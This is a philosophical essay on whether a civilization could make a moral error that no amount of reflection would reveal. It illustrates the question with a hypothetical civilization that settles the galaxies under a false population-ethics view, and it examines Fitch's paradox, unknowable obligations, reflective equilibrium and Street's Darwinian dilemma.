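# Moral error that no one could ever recognize, and what it means for existential security

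## Moral realism, lock-in and existential security

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants, even on reflection. Realists often expect that people who reason carefully for long enough will find those truths, but realism does not imply that they will. If this expectation is wrong, a civilization could hold a false moral view, examine it indefinitely and never discover the error. This possibility matters to philosophers who study humanity's long-term prospects, because they need to say when a civilization counts as safe.

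In a hypothetical future, a civilization descended from humanity, the "settled civilization", has settled every galaxy it can reach and filled them with minds that live briefly, feel intense happiness and hardly differ from one another. The settlers did this because they hold a moral view, B, on which such a future is about the best possible. B is false. On the true view, A, good lives need length and variety, so the settlers have lost most of the value they could have achieved. No one suffers or objects. Their thinkers reconsider the question from time to time, with better arguments and clearer thinking than before, and conclude each time that B is true.

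A thoughtful person could hold B. In 2025 the philosopher William MacAskill compared two futures with the same number of people, n. In Variety, each life is unique and has a very high level of welfare, w. In Homogeneity, the lives are exact copies at level w + ε, where ε is greater than zero but as small as you like. Two principles from population ethics, the field that asks how to rank futures with different people in them, together imply that Homogeneity is better. Under Anonymity, a population's value depends only on how many lives there are at each level of welfare, not on who the people are or whether they resemble each other. Under Strong Pareto, a change is an improvement if it leaves the same people in existence and makes at least one of them better off and nobody worse off. As far as MacAskill knows, every impartial theory in the literature satisfies both principles, even though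 Variety seems intuitively much better.

The shortness of the settlers' lives raises a separate dispute. On a "critical-level" view, a life adds value only to the extent that its lifetime welfare exceeds some threshold c, so n lives at level w contribute n(w − c). A mind that is blissful for an afternoon may never accumulate enough welfare to reach c, in which case each additional such mind makes the world worse. A need not imply this, because the example requires only that most of the possible value is lost.

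### Realism and convergence

If realism is true, the settlers' unanimity does not make B correct. Jonathan Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, observes that agreement does not make an act right, just as it does not make a bomb safe. Moral anti-realism is the denial of realism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* sorts it into three forms. Noncognitivists think that moral judgments do not aim at truth. Error theorists think that they aim at truth but never succeed, because there are no moral facts. Non-objectivists think that there are moral facts but that these depend on us, as a diamond's price does but its carbon composition does not.

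Convergence is the agreement that different reasoners would reach if each reflected long and well from their own starting point. Realism concerns what makes a moral belief true, so someone can accept it without expecting convergence, or expect convergence without being a realist. Robson (2022), in *Magistrates, Mobs, and Moral Disagreement*, defends both as "convergentist realism". An anti-realist could also expect convergence, because human sentiments may be similar enough to lead people to the same moral views without any independent moral truth. But anti-realists need not expect convergence. Davis, in *An Alternative to Relativism*, argues that even if moral truth depends on human responses and practices, fully informed people who make no ordinary mistake of reasoning could still disagree about what it is, and at least one of them would be wrong.

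The remaining view is non-convergent realism, which here means moral realism without any guarantee that good reflection leads everyone, or anyone, to the moral truth. It is compatible with plenty of moral knowledge, and even with eventual agreement on every question, as long as nothing guarantees that agreement.

A good many philosophers have thought this combination untenable. Patrick Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019), states the assumption behind their view as a "Convergence Thesis": if some moral disagreements would persist among rational, open-minded people who knew all the relevant non-moral facts, then moral realism is false. Hassan's list of its supporters includes opponents of realism such as J. L. Mackie and defenders such as Derek Parfit. The one denial that Hassan cites is by Sarah McGrath (2010), in *Moral Realism without Convergence*, who finds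 no reason to believe the thesis and argues that realists are committed only to trivial claims about convergence. (A trivial claim would be, for instance, that people who believed all the moral truths and no falsehoods would agree.)

McGrath seems to be right about the logic. Realism as defined above contains nothing about how anyone comes to know moral facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a guarantee of access to them needs its own argument. If anything, realism makes such a guarantee harder to defend, since we could all be mistaken about facts that do not depend on our minds. Still, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), few realists want to concede that moral facts are inaccessible. Richard Boyd includes accessibility in the definition of realism, and Russ Shafer-Landau describes realism without it as "a logically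 coherent position that contains about zero appeal". For the settled civilization, only the coherence matters, because an unattractive view can still be true, and the settlers would have no way of telling if this one were.

The settlers also agree with each other completely, which non-convergent realism allows for in two ways. They may agree because they share a starting point, while reasoners who began elsewhere would arrive at A or at something else again. Or perhaps every reasoner anywhere would end at B, and B would still be false. The agreement shows little by itself in either case, because people can come to agree for reasons that have nothing to do with moral facts, as Hassan argues against philosophers who treat growing moral agreement as evidence for realism. For example, most Mormons now disapprove of plural marriage, but whether or not they are right, a good deal of that change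 is due to the heavy pressure from the US government under which the Mormon Church gave up the practice in 1890.

### Existential security

In *The precipice* (2020), Toby Ord defines an existential risk as one that could destroy humanity's long-term potential. Ord understands the loss of that potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures, whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilization never recovers, or a dystopia with no way out.

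Lock-in is a state in which a civilization's values or institutions have become practically impossible to change. In *Against Maxipok*, a summary published by Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term future, MacAskill and Guive Assadi warn that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all reach that state within the coming century. The familiar examples involve force, such as a regime that nobody can overthrow. The settled civilization's values are locked in only because every honest review of them confirms B. It has no censors, and it could in principle rebuild its galaxies differently tomorrow.

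Ord describes existential security as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it is the first of three phases in the strategy he proposes for humanity. EA Forum's *Existential security*, an entry in the effective altruism community's wiki, divides this work into preserving humanity's potential by dealing with the most pressing risks and protecting that potential by putting lasting safeguards in place against later ones.

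The risk has to stay low because small risks accumulate. At a constant 1% per century, Ord calculates, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, which is about 5% of the time it has already survived. The chance of getting through those 100 centuries is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or roughly 37%, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. Suppose instead that the risk begins at 1% and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. The chance of never suffering a catastrophe is then

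(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.9046,

or about 90.46%, however many centuries go by. The product settles at a positive number because the risks themselves have a finite sum: 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.1. When individual risks are this small, the chance of escaping all of them is close to e^(−0.1), or 90.48%, and the exact product comes out slightly lower. A steady risk would also do, provided that it was minute and the future had an end. One chance in 100 trillion per year, kept up for a trillion years, adds up to only about 1%.

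This arithmetic does not settle which events to count as catastrophes. The settlers could estimate their risks from war, disease and dying stars, multiply the factors together and correctly arrive at 90% or better. But if adopting B counts as a catastrophe, theirs has already happened, and the figure is the chance that what remains will last.

Ord's second phase looks like the natural safeguard. Once humanity is secure, it would enter a "Long Reflection" to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. It would then move on to the third phase, achieving its potential. EA Forum's *Long reflection* collects proposals for how long this period should last, which range from centuries to millions of years. The passage that sets out the period's aim, reproduced in the blog essay *Reading List Preview* (2022), ranks three possible results. The best would be the true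 answer, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, humanity should look for the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection, and failing that, for the best available way to reconcile the views that remain.

The settlers could say that they made themselves safe, reflected for as long as anyone could ask, and then built what their reflection recommended. They would also say that they had found the true answer. But reaching the truth and converging on a falsehood look the same to the people reflecting, so Ord's ranking, though sensible, gives them no way to tell which they have done. *Reading List Preview* raises a version of this worry, that everyone might be wrong together and that whatever made them wrong could also spoil any attempt at correction. The paper suggests staying open to revision, but this doesn't help the settled civilization, which is already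 open to revision.

### Moral error and accurate convergence

In 2025, MacAskill defined a *moral error* as an outcome in which most future beings endorse their civilization, but an enormous amount of value is lost because they prefer the wrong things. A *mistopia* is a society only a small fraction as good as it could have been, though it can still be better than an empty universe and far better than the world today. MacAskill thinks moral error is the most likely way to end up in a mistopia. The settled civilization is an example of both.

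The absence of complaint is weaker evidence than it seems that nothing is wrong. MacAskill notes that much past moral progress came about because mistreated people could speak up for themselves, but designed beings can be made to approve of whatever lives they get. Moreover, the main loss in the settled civilization is the longer and more varied lives that nobody ever led, and there is no one to complain on their behalf.

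MacAskill's definition does not require moral realism. On a simple subjectivist view, calling one future better than another means that I would prefer it after enough reflection in ideal conditions. A future then contains a moral error if it lacks most of what I would value after that reflection. But the person whose reflection sets the standard could always, in principle, recognize such an error. Judged by their own reflection, the settlers have made no error. They can be wrong in a way that no amount of reflection by anyone would reveal only if there is a moral truth independent of all such reflection, as non-convergent realism holds.

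In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask whether humanity can expect *widespread, accurate and motivational convergence*, meaning that under reasonably good conditions, most of those who hold power would come to see correctly what makes a future good and be motivated, to a significant degree, to bring it about. Conditions are "reasonably good" when nothing major, such as an early lock-in, would stop motivated people from producing a future that achieves most of the possible value. The motivation is a desire to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, rather than attachment to a particular cause one believes is best, so someone who has it would change course on learning of a mistake.

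MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that such convergence is likely. The settled civilization comes as close to it as a civilization can while still being wrong. Everyone agrees, and the settlers want what is best so sincerely that they would begin dismantling their work if anyone could show them that A was true. Their only failing is their mistaken moral view, which more goodwill would not correct and, by hypothesis, more thought would not correct either.

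It is unclear whether a flaw that nobody could detect makes the settled civilization insecure. Ord's account gives some reason to think it does. The settlers are locked into a future with a small part of the value it could have had, and the EA Forum's entry on dystopia records that Ord's typology includes dystopias that most of their inhabitants desire. But "security" ordinarily means protection against things that might yet go wrong, and the settlers have as much of that as anyone could want. It is also not obvious how they could use a warning about a flaw they could never find. Still, the loss is just as large if we don't call it "existential". MacAskill and Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that many interventions can substantially affect the long-term future without reducing existential risk, so a loss can be large and worth preventing whatever it is called.

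## What would make a moral error unrecognizable

The settlers might never discover that B is false because they haven't thought about it enough. They might also have thought about it as well as they could and still missed an answer that other minds would have found. Or the answer might be one that no possible mind could find. An argument for one of these possibilities often doesn't establish the others, so it helps to name them.

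### Three grades of hidden error

A moral error is *unnoticed* if nobody in the civilization ever recognizes it. It is *internally unrecognizable* if nobody there would recognize it through any reflection the civilization could carry out. It is *absolutely unrecognizable* if no possible agent would recognize it, even one who knew all the non-moral facts and reasoned ideally.

Explaining how a moral error could go unnoticed doesn't require a special theory of morality. A society could keep slaves for its entire existence without anyone asking whether slavery was wrong, though an afternoon of honest thought might have been enough to see that it was. The settlers have done much more thinking than that, and by hypothesis further thought would not reveal their error, so it is at least internally unrecognizable.

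Non-convergent realism easily allows this, because the conclusions careful reasoners reach may depend on where they start. If the settlers all begin with Anonymity and Strong Pareto, rather than with a strong intuition that varied lives are better, every change they would count as an improvement in their thinking may leave B in place, which would make B a stable moral error.

The settlers are wrong only if they and the defenders of A use "good" for the same property. If no amount of reflection would bring the two groups to agree, it is less obvious that they do. Perhaps each group uses the word for a different property, in which case B could be true of what the settlers call good. The paper *Normative realism* asks whether realists can explain how speakers refer to the same property without appealing to ideal convergence. Anyone who says the settlers are mistaken needs such an explanation.

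Absolutely unrecognizable error requires a stronger claim. If the result of reflection depends on the starting point, some starting points may well lead to A. A traveler who grew up far from the settled civilization might reach A through reflection. She would then believe the truth and think that the settlers are making a terrible mistake. But she couldn't show them this, because her arguments would rest on intuitions they lack, and they would have equally good arguments resting on their own intuitions.

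It is harder to say whether she knows it. Some philosophers think that knowledge has to be *safe*, meaning that the believer could not easily have been wrong using the same methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that moral disagreement may be a sign that our moral beliefs are unsafe, since it shows that people can use our methods and reach the opposite conclusion. If the traveler could just as easily have been born a settler, and would then have reasoned her way to B with equal care, her belief seems to be true only by luck.

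But a lot depends on what counts as "easily" and "the same method", and both are hard to define, as the encyclopedia's entry acknowledges. If the traveler's intuitions are part of her method, then the settlers do not share it, and their failure is no evidence that hers is unreliable. Ralph Wedgwood considers a similar case, in which a demon might have given us all different moral beliefs. According to Suikkanen's *Anti-luminosity and anti-realism in metaethics*, Wedgwood holds that this possibility is arguably too remote to threaten our moral knowledge. The traveler could regard a childhood among the settlers as equally remote. Depending on how the two terms are defined, she is either lucky or knows something that she cannot prove to anyone who doubts it.

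To hold that no possible agent could recognize the settlers' error, a realist would therefore have to say that no starting point leads to knowledge of A, and the lack of a guarantee doesn't establish that. Hunt (2020), in *Unscrutable Morality*, reports that David Chalmers finds this kind of realism implausible because the best reason to be a moral realist is that we seem to have moral knowledge. This objection is good against the view that all moral truths are unknowable but much weaker against the view that only one is, because we could know that cruelty is wrong and still never be able to know the value of variety. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists may have little reason to claim more than that we can know some moral facts in favorable circumstances. They can stay agnostic about the very general, theoretical ones over which philosophers disagree, and the dispute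 between A and B looks like one of those. Tersman and Risberg (2020), in *Moral Realism and the Argument from Skepticism*, add that realists have mostly tried to explain how moral knowledge is possible and have spent less time on why its impossibility would be a problem for realism.

### Truths that nobody ever knows

A short proof seems to show that some truths could not possibly be known. The logician Frederic Fitch published it in a 1963 paper about value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) traces it to a 1945 referee's report, whose anonymous author turned out to be Alonzo Church. Fitch wanted to say that something is valuable to a person if there is some truth such that the person would desire the thing if they knew that truth. But if a truth p is unknowable, "if she knew p, she would desire it" is trivially true of anything, so everything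 would count as valuable to her. Fitch therefore restricted the analysis to truths that someone could know.

Write Kp for "someone, at some time, knows that p", and let p be view A. The claim that A is true and that nobody ever knows it is then p ∧ ¬Kp. Suppose that somebody does know this whole claim:

1. K(p ∧ ¬Kp). This is the supposition.
2. Kp ∧ K¬Kp. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them.
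3. Kp ∧ ¬Kp. Nobody can know a falsehood, so if someone knows that ¬Kp, then ¬Kp is true.
4. ¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). Line 3 is a contradiction, so the supposition is false.
5. □¬K(p ∧ ¬Kp). The argument so far has used only general principles about knowledge and no facts about the world, so its result holds necessarily.
6. ¬◇K(p ∧ ¬Kp). It is impossible for anyone to know that A is true and that nobody ever knows it.

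If even one moral truth is never known, there is a truth about it that nobody could know. This is awkward for philosophers who think every truth is knowable, because it seems to commit them to the view that every truth is actually known by someone at some time.

The proof shows much less about A itself, because it requires only that nobody ever knows A. The encyclopedia's entry borrows an example from Timothy Williamson, the sentence "There is a fragment of Roman pottery at that spot." Anyone could find out whether this is true by digging. But if there is a fragment and nobody ever digs, then "there is a fragment there and nobody ever knows it" is an unknowable truth, even though someone could have known that the fragment was there. In the same way, the slave-keeping society under the volcano satisfies all six lines, though its error merely went unnoticed.

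Neil Tennant calls a statement "Cartesian" if no contradiction follows from supposing that someone knows it. Fitch's conjunction is not Cartesian, but A is, since someone could know without contradiction that good lives need length and variety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the unknowability in Fitch's proof as "structural" and raises the question of whether there is a more substantial kind, which would come from a statement's subject matter. The settlers' predicament would require this second kind, and Fitch's proof gives no reason to think that it exists.

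But the proof does limit what anyone can offer as an example, because nobody can know that a particular claim is a moral truth that no one will ever know. The settled civilization is no exception. Its story stipulates that A is true, but stipulating something is not the same as knowing it. If any reader knows that good lives need length and variety, then A is not a truth that nobody ever knows. If no reader knows it, the example might be accurate, but no reader can know that it is. The settled civilization, like any example that might replace it, can therefore only stand in for a case of permanently unknown moral truth.

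This restriction is weaker if K covers fewer people. If Kp means "some settler, at some time, knows that p", the same six lines show that no settler could know both that A is true and that no settler ever knows it. The traveler could know both without contradiction, provided that she knows A. We can also be confident that there are permanently unknown moral truths without being able to identify one. Similarly, a librarian can be sure that the collection contains sentences nobody will ever read, but any sentence read aloud as an example would no longer be one of them. We would lack known examples whether or not such truths exist, so the lack of examples is not evidence against them.

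### Obligations that an agent cannot know

Moral truths may seem different from facts about pottery, because morality is supposed to guide what we do. A duty that its bearer could never discover gives no guidance, so one might doubt that it is a duty at all. Philosophers express this doubt as the Access principle, according to which an act is obligatory only if its agent can know that it is.

Sorensen (1995), in *Unknowable Obligations*, challenges the principle with a case about two buttons. One will destroy Greensboro and the other will save it. Doing nothing will also destroy the city, and you have no way to tell which button is which. Sorensen argues that you ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city. If so, you are obliged to push one particular button and cannot know that you are.

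Sider (1995), in *Sorensen on Unknowable Obligations*, defends Access. Someone who pushes the wrong button can say, "I had no way of knowing," and this is a good excuse. An act with a good excuse does not seem wrong, and if pushing the button was not wrong, there was no obligation to refrain. An opponent can reply that the excuse removes only the blame. But Sider points out that this reply relies on a similar principle about blame, that an act is blameworthy only if its agent could have known it would be. He thinks something like this principle about blame is true, but he is more agnostic about Access because he is unsure whether acting wrongly always makes a person blameworthy.

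Sorensen also argues that Access would make it too easy to escape one's duties. An heir who suspects that a will requires a gift to charity could burn it unread and so have no way of knowing about the obligation. Sider accepts that the heir no longer has to give the money once the will is gone, but says that the heir did have that obligation while the will could still be read, as well as an obligation not to burn it. Similarly, if the settlers' founders could have known A, and designed descendants who could not, then on Sider's view the descendants do nothing wrong by following B, but the founders may have done wrong by designing them.

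Another objection is that Access implies that too much of the world is knowable. If my obligations depend on certain background facts, then I may have to be able to know those facts in order to know my obligations. Sider replies that anyone drawn to Access will reject moral theories on which an act's status depends on inaccessible facts, such as its consequences in the distant future. His reply is consistent, but it makes Access hard to accept for many people who care about humanity's long-term prospects, since they often think that consequences in the distant future are what matters.

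Neither side's argument applies to the settlers' error. In Sorensen's case, you know that you ought to save the city, and you would know which button to push if someone labeled them. So the case could refute Access without showing that any moral principle is unknowable. And if Access is true, it limits only what agents are obliged to do, while A and B are views about which futures are better. The settlers may have had no obligation to build the future that is best according to A, and may deserve no blame for building another, but the one they built could still contain only a small part of the value that was possible.

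### The parent who looks away

A different argument, which Suikkanen adapts from Williamson, is meant to show that moral truths can be unknowable even in everyday life. Williamson used it against the idea that our own feelings are "luminous". A condition is luminous if, whenever it holds, we are in a position to know that it does. Feeling cold may seem luminous, and many philosophers have assumed that moral facts are too.

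In Suikkanen's main case, which comes from Miriam Schoenfield, Darryl is watching his two-year-old daughter play in a city park. He may look away for a second, but not for five minutes. The argument has four premises:

- *Beginning*: Darryl may look away for 1 second.
- *End*: Darryl may not look away for 300 seconds.
- *Knowability*: if an action is permissible, we are in a position to know that it is.
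- *Margin for error*: if we know that Darryl may look away for n seconds, then he may look away for n + 1 seconds.

These claims cannot all be true. By Beginning, Darryl may look away for 1 second. By Knowability, we can know this, so by Margin for error he may look away for 2 seconds. We can know that too, so he may look away for 3 seconds, and 299 such steps lead to the conclusion that he may look away for 300 seconds, which contradicts End.

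Beginning and End seem undeniable, so we have to reject one of the other two. Suikkanen derives Margin for error, which looks suspicious at first, from two more plausible claims. The first is a safety condition, on which we know that an act is permissible only if we are right in all sufficiently similar cases where we believe that a similar act is permissible. The second is the psychological claim that we tend to treat like cases alike, so if we believe that Darryl may look away for n seconds, there is a very similar case in which we would believe the same of n + 1 seconds. Suikkanen needs the second claim because a person might otherwise stop believing that looking away is permissible at exactly the point where it becomes wrong.

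Suppose the last permissible duration is 40 seconds. If we believe 40 seconds is permissible, we are also disposed to believe 41 seconds is permissible, which is false. We could too easily have been wrong, so our belief about 40 seconds, though true, is not knowledge. On this reasoning, Knowability is false, and there are moral facts we cannot know. Some critics instead reject the safety condition, or deny that a plausible version of it supports Margin for error. Suikkanen leaves that dispute open and mainly aims to show that most anti-realist theories can explain such unknowable facts, so the argument cannot by itself support realism.

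Rach Cosker-Rowland raises two objections to using the argument in ethics. One, which draws on Wedgwood, is that basic moral truths are necessary, so a true moral belief could not have been false, and it seems to follow that it cannot be unsafe. Suikkanen answers that the argument requires only that a neighboring belief, about 41 seconds, is false in the actual world, not that the belief about 40 seconds is false in some other possible world.

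Cosker-Rowland's other objection is more important here. It is that idealized reasoners would know, to the millisecond, what could happen during every possible distraction and how likely it was, so they might change their verdict exactly where the risk became too great. The psychological claim would then be false of them, and the argument for Margin for error depends on that claim. Suikkanen replies that the question was whether moral facts are knowable for beings like us, perhaps with modest improvements, and that the argument allows for creatures who can tell much more finely than we can which acts are permissible.

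This seems right as a defense of the argument, but it gives up the claim that some moral errors are absolutely unrecognizable. It even casts doubt on how far the argument applies to the settlers, who have had as long as they like to sharpen their judgment and may by now be closer to Cosker-Rowland's reasoners than to Darryl.

The errors are also very small. Someone who thinks that 41 seconds are permissible is wrong, but the child is hardly less safe than at 40. The difference between A and B is much larger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the moral questions that most plausibly involve vagueness overlap poorly with those that competent people disagree about most fiercely. If the dispute between A and B were borderline, we would expect good reasoners to notice this and withhold judgment, but the settlers are sure of B.

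### Small errors and many lives

A small moral error might become a large one if a civilization repeated it often enough. For example, an unknowable mistake about which lives are worth creating could affect every life in every galaxy the civilization settled. Such a mistake is possible only if the uncertainty extends to moral principles themselves, and Suikkanen argues that it can.

Suppose we accept the utilitarian principle that we ought to maximize total happiness, and that happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, as the philosopher Daniel Haybron holds. We can construct a series of properties, such as happiness₁ and happiness₂, each slightly different from the last. Having happiness₁ takes strong feelings of joy, absorption and tranquility, along with dispositions to a full range of good moods. At the far end of the series, a single, very narrow mood disposition is enough.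 We know that the principle requires us to promote happiness₁ and does not require us to promote the trivial property at the end. By the reasoning in Darryl's case, for some properties in between, we cannot know whether the principle requires us to promote them. This time, missing empirical information is not to blame, because we know everything about how our actions affect people's emotions.

The number of lives does not by itself turn this into a moral catastrophe. On the critical-level view, if the threshold c is about 10 and everyone lives at level 100, each life contributes about 90. If the settlers' estimate of c is off by 0.02, they misjudge the value of their future by roughly 0.02%, whether it contains a thousand people or a trillion. The absolute error grows with the population, but the total value grows in the same proportion. Whether a future is a mistopia depends on the fraction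 of the possible value that it achieves, and a larger population does not by itself change that fraction.

It is different if the lives are very close to the threshold. Suppose a civilization must choose between Dense, with a trillion lives at level 10, and Sparse, with a million lives at level 100:

| | Value if c = 9.99 | Value if c = 10.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | +10 billion | −10 billion |
| Sparse | about +90 million | about +90 million |

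If c is 9.99, Dense is more than a hundred times better than Sparse. If c is 10.01, Dense is far worse than an empty universe. If the limits of moral knowledge leave both values of c open, a borderline error of 0.02 would be undetectable, yet it would determine whether the civilization had done something wonderful or terrible.

Few civilizations would probably be in this position. Each life just above the threshold adds almost no value, so a civilization trying to do as much good as possible has little reason to create such lives. Suppose it could use the same resources for 900 billion lives at level 11. These would be worth about 900 billion whichever value of c is correct, or about ninety times the most that Dense could be worth. Only a civilization that for some reason could not raise its people's welfare even slightly would have to gamble on exactly where the threshold is.

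A sharper cutoff would make the danger more serious. If a mind with happiness₄₀ had full value and a mind with happiness₄₁ had none, a civilization could lose everything by missing the cutoff by one step. But the emotional states in Suikkanen's series weaken gradually, and it would be strange if their value did not fade with them. A civilization could also take the precaution of making minds that are happy by any standard. And people who understood the argument would know roughly where the uncertain region was, even if they could not find the exact cutoff. The settlers have no such warning, because their minds are intensely happy and, according to A, the problem is how short and similar their lives are.

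### What one person can know

Hunt argues from the nature of emotions that no single person could know every moral truth. The argument depends on moral sensibility theory, the view that we learn moral truths through our emotional responses. Chalmers had suggested that an ideal reasoner with the right emotional sensibility could work out all the moral truths using a "Cosmoscope", an imaginary device that displays all the physical facts and lets its user know what any experience is like.

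Hunt thinks that even an ideal emoter with a Cosmoscope would fail. Some emotions exclude each other, such as fear and a feeling of safety, so nobody could have all the relevant ones at once. Having them one after another would not help, because some experiences permanently change a person's character and prevent them from learning what other experiences could have taught. We may also be able to grasp some moral truths only during a particular experience, such as thinking that we are about to die. And some responses are possible only for people in a particular position in life. Seneca observed that a gift that honors one person may insult another, depending on whether the recipient is the giver's superior, inferior or equal, and nobody can receive the same gift as all three.

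One might object that a person could learn the remaining truths from others, just as we rely on chemists for chemistry. Hunt replies that neither testimony nor memory fully substitutes for the experience. That seems plausible if knowing a moral truth means appreciating it first-hand, but less so if a justified true belief from a reliable witness is enough.

Hunt concludes that for every person there is some moral truth that this person cannot know. Even if this is true, it does not follow that there is some moral truth that no one can know, just as every library can lack some book without any one book being missing from all of them. Hunt explicitly allows that humanity as a whole might know all the moral truths, with each of millions of people knowing a small part.

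The settlers, however, are badly placed to divide the work this way. Their lives are so alike that if one of them cannot learn something, the others probably cannot either. If sensibility theory is true, and if it takes a long or unusual life to appreciate why length and variety matter, then the whole civilization could be unable to grasp A, even though it would be obvious to the traveler. The settlers could in principle create a few long-lived, unusual minds and ask them. But B gives them no reason to expect such minds to see anything new, and if the newcomers defended A, the settlers might conclude that the experiment had produced people with poor moral judgment.

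## How the moral truth could lie beyond all reflection

Settlers who created a few unusual minds and then dismissed their opinions would meet ordinary standards of reasoning. Careful people generally judge a new moral claim by the moral beliefs they already have, since they have little else to go on. John Rawls named this method reflective equilibrium, and most moral philosophers use some version of it.

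### Reflective equilibrium

Someone using the method starts with her judgments about particular cases, general principles that seem plausible, and whatever she knows about the non-moral facts. She sets aside judgments she made in anger or had something to gain from, and looks for principles that would explain the rest. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, she gives up or amends whichever she is less sure of, then checks whether the change has created new conflicts. In more demanding versions, she also studies rival theories and the best arguments for them. She reaches equilibrium when her principles account for her judgments and she can think of no reason to change either.

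The settlers' founders would have met a conflict early on. Nobody can consistently accept both Anonymity and Strong Pareto and also judge that Variety is better than Homogeneity. Suppose that one of the founders and an ancestor of the traveler begin with these degrees of confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Founder | Traveler's ancestor |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Strong Pareto | 0.95 | 0.95 |
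| Variety is better than Homogeneity | 0.70 | 0.90 |

At least one of the three claims must be false, so anyone's confidence in them should add up to at most 2. The founder's adds up to 2.50 and the ancestor's to 2.55, so both have to revise. Each gives up the claim she is least sure of. The founder drops the intuition about Variety and the ancestor drops Anonymity.

Each then explains away the claim she rejected. The founder decides that Variety seemed better to her because imagining billions of identical lives is boring, though living one is not. The ancestor decides that she mistook Anonymity, a good rule for treating existing people fairly, for a rule about whom to create. Both explanations are sensible, and both make the surviving claims look stronger. By the time the question is reopened, the founder's descendants may be 95% sure of Anonymity and regard the intuition about Variety as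 a known illusion. More non-moral information might not help, because both sides could know exactly how bored everyone gets and still disagree about whether sameness matters.

The two equilibria contradict each other, so at least one is false, even though both thinkers followed the rules of the method. Coherence means that a person's beliefs fit together, and false beliefs can fit together too.

A realist might reply that one of the two must have started with unreasonable confidence in something, but even if that's true, the method gives her no way to find out which one. The method also depends on choices about how to reflect. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse mention how much weight to give intuitions compared with simplicity, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far to let reflection move you from your starting views. They raise this as a problem for people who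 think that morality depends on our own idealized preferences. Realists can say that some of these choices are correct, but they still have to make them by reflecting, which relies on the choices they have already made.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

If starting points matter this much, we should ask where ours come from. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that they come largely from natural selection, and that realists cannot explain why selection would have given us true values. Her argument has five steps:

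1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what we value.
2. A realist must say either that this influence is unrelated to the independent truths about value or that it is related to them.
3. If it is unrelated, most of our value judgments are probably false.
4. If it is related, the relation must be that selection favored ancestors who could grasp those truths, which is a poor scientific explanation of what we value.
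5. So realists have no acceptable account of how selection relates to moral truth.

In support of step 1, Street points out that people in very different cultures think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favors. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Selection acted directly on basic inclinations to feel that a situation calls for a certain response, which chimpanzees seem to share, rather than on judgments such as "one ought to help those who help you", which people probably don't inherit. If we had evolved more like lions, males might feel called on to kill other males' offspring, and our considered moral views would presumably be different too. Street presents this history as well-founded speculation and makes her conclusion conditional on it.

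To explain step 3, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat, which could then arrive only by luck. The obvious objection is that we can steer by thinking critically about our values, as people have done for thousands of years. Street replies that rational reflection always assesses some value judgments in terms of others. If selection contaminated all our value judgments, it also contaminated the ones we use to assess the rest.

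This reply is strongest if the errors have a common source. If a person has many unrelated false beliefs, they will often conflict, and resolving the conflicts may improve her beliefs. But errors that all come from the same pressure are likely to be consistent with one another, as the settlers' are, so she won't find them by looking for inconsistencies.

Step 4 concerns what Street calls the tracking account. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favored our ability to respond to reasons, much as it favored speed in cheetahs. Street prefers an "adaptive link" account, on which a value judgment connects a circumstance with a useful response, rather like the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap on an insect. Judging that I should help someone who helped me makes me do so, and this benefited my ancestors whether or not the judgment was true. She argues that this account is simpler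 and clearer than the tracking account and better explains why we make these judgments rather than others.

Street concludes that we should give up realism, because she finds it far-fetched that most of our values are wrong. A non-convergent realist could instead keep realism and accept that some of our values may be wrong in ways reflection cannot correct. But it is hard to limit this doubt to only some values. Natural selection shaped our horror of cruelty at least as much as our opinions about distant galaxies, so a realist who uses Street's argument to explain the settlers' error needs a reason to exempt her own firmest convictions.

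The settlers could even use the argument to defend B. Their philosophers might say that a taste for variety is to be expected in the descendants of foragers, who did better if they tired of one berry patch and looked for another. Natural selection would not have favored Anonymity in this way, because Anonymity requires us to ignore who our relatives are. They would therefore discard the intuition behind A as an evolutionary relic and keep the principle behind B. Their argument is respectable, but it would make them more confident of something false.

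### Insensitive beliefs

A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not hold it if it were false. Someone who reads the temperature from a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees does not have a sensitive belief, because they would believe it was 20 degrees whatever the temperature was. The worry about realism is that we would likewise hold the same moral beliefs whatever the moral truth was. This is easiest to see on *nonnaturalist* realism, the view that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing in the natural world. If such facts were different, our brains and our history would be just the same.

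This affects how much anyone can learn from the settlers' agreement. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses as follows:

odds of B over A afterwards = odds beforehand × P(settlers endorse B | B is true) / P(settlers endorse B | A is true).

If the settlers would endorse B whether A or B is true, the fraction equals 1. An outsider who thought A and B were equally likely should still think so after learning that the settlers had endorsed B for a billion years.

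An insensitive belief can still be knowledge. Schechter, in *Five Kinds of Epistemic Arguments Against Robust Moral Realism*, borrows an example from Ernest Sosa. I drop a bag of trash down the chute and soon know that it is in the basement, though I would believe this even if the bag had got stuck. Schechter adds that even if moral beliefs fall short of knowledge, they can be true and justified, which he thinks should be good enough for a realist. But I trust the chute because I have other evidence that bags rarely get stuck in it, and we have no separate record of how often moral intuitions are correct.

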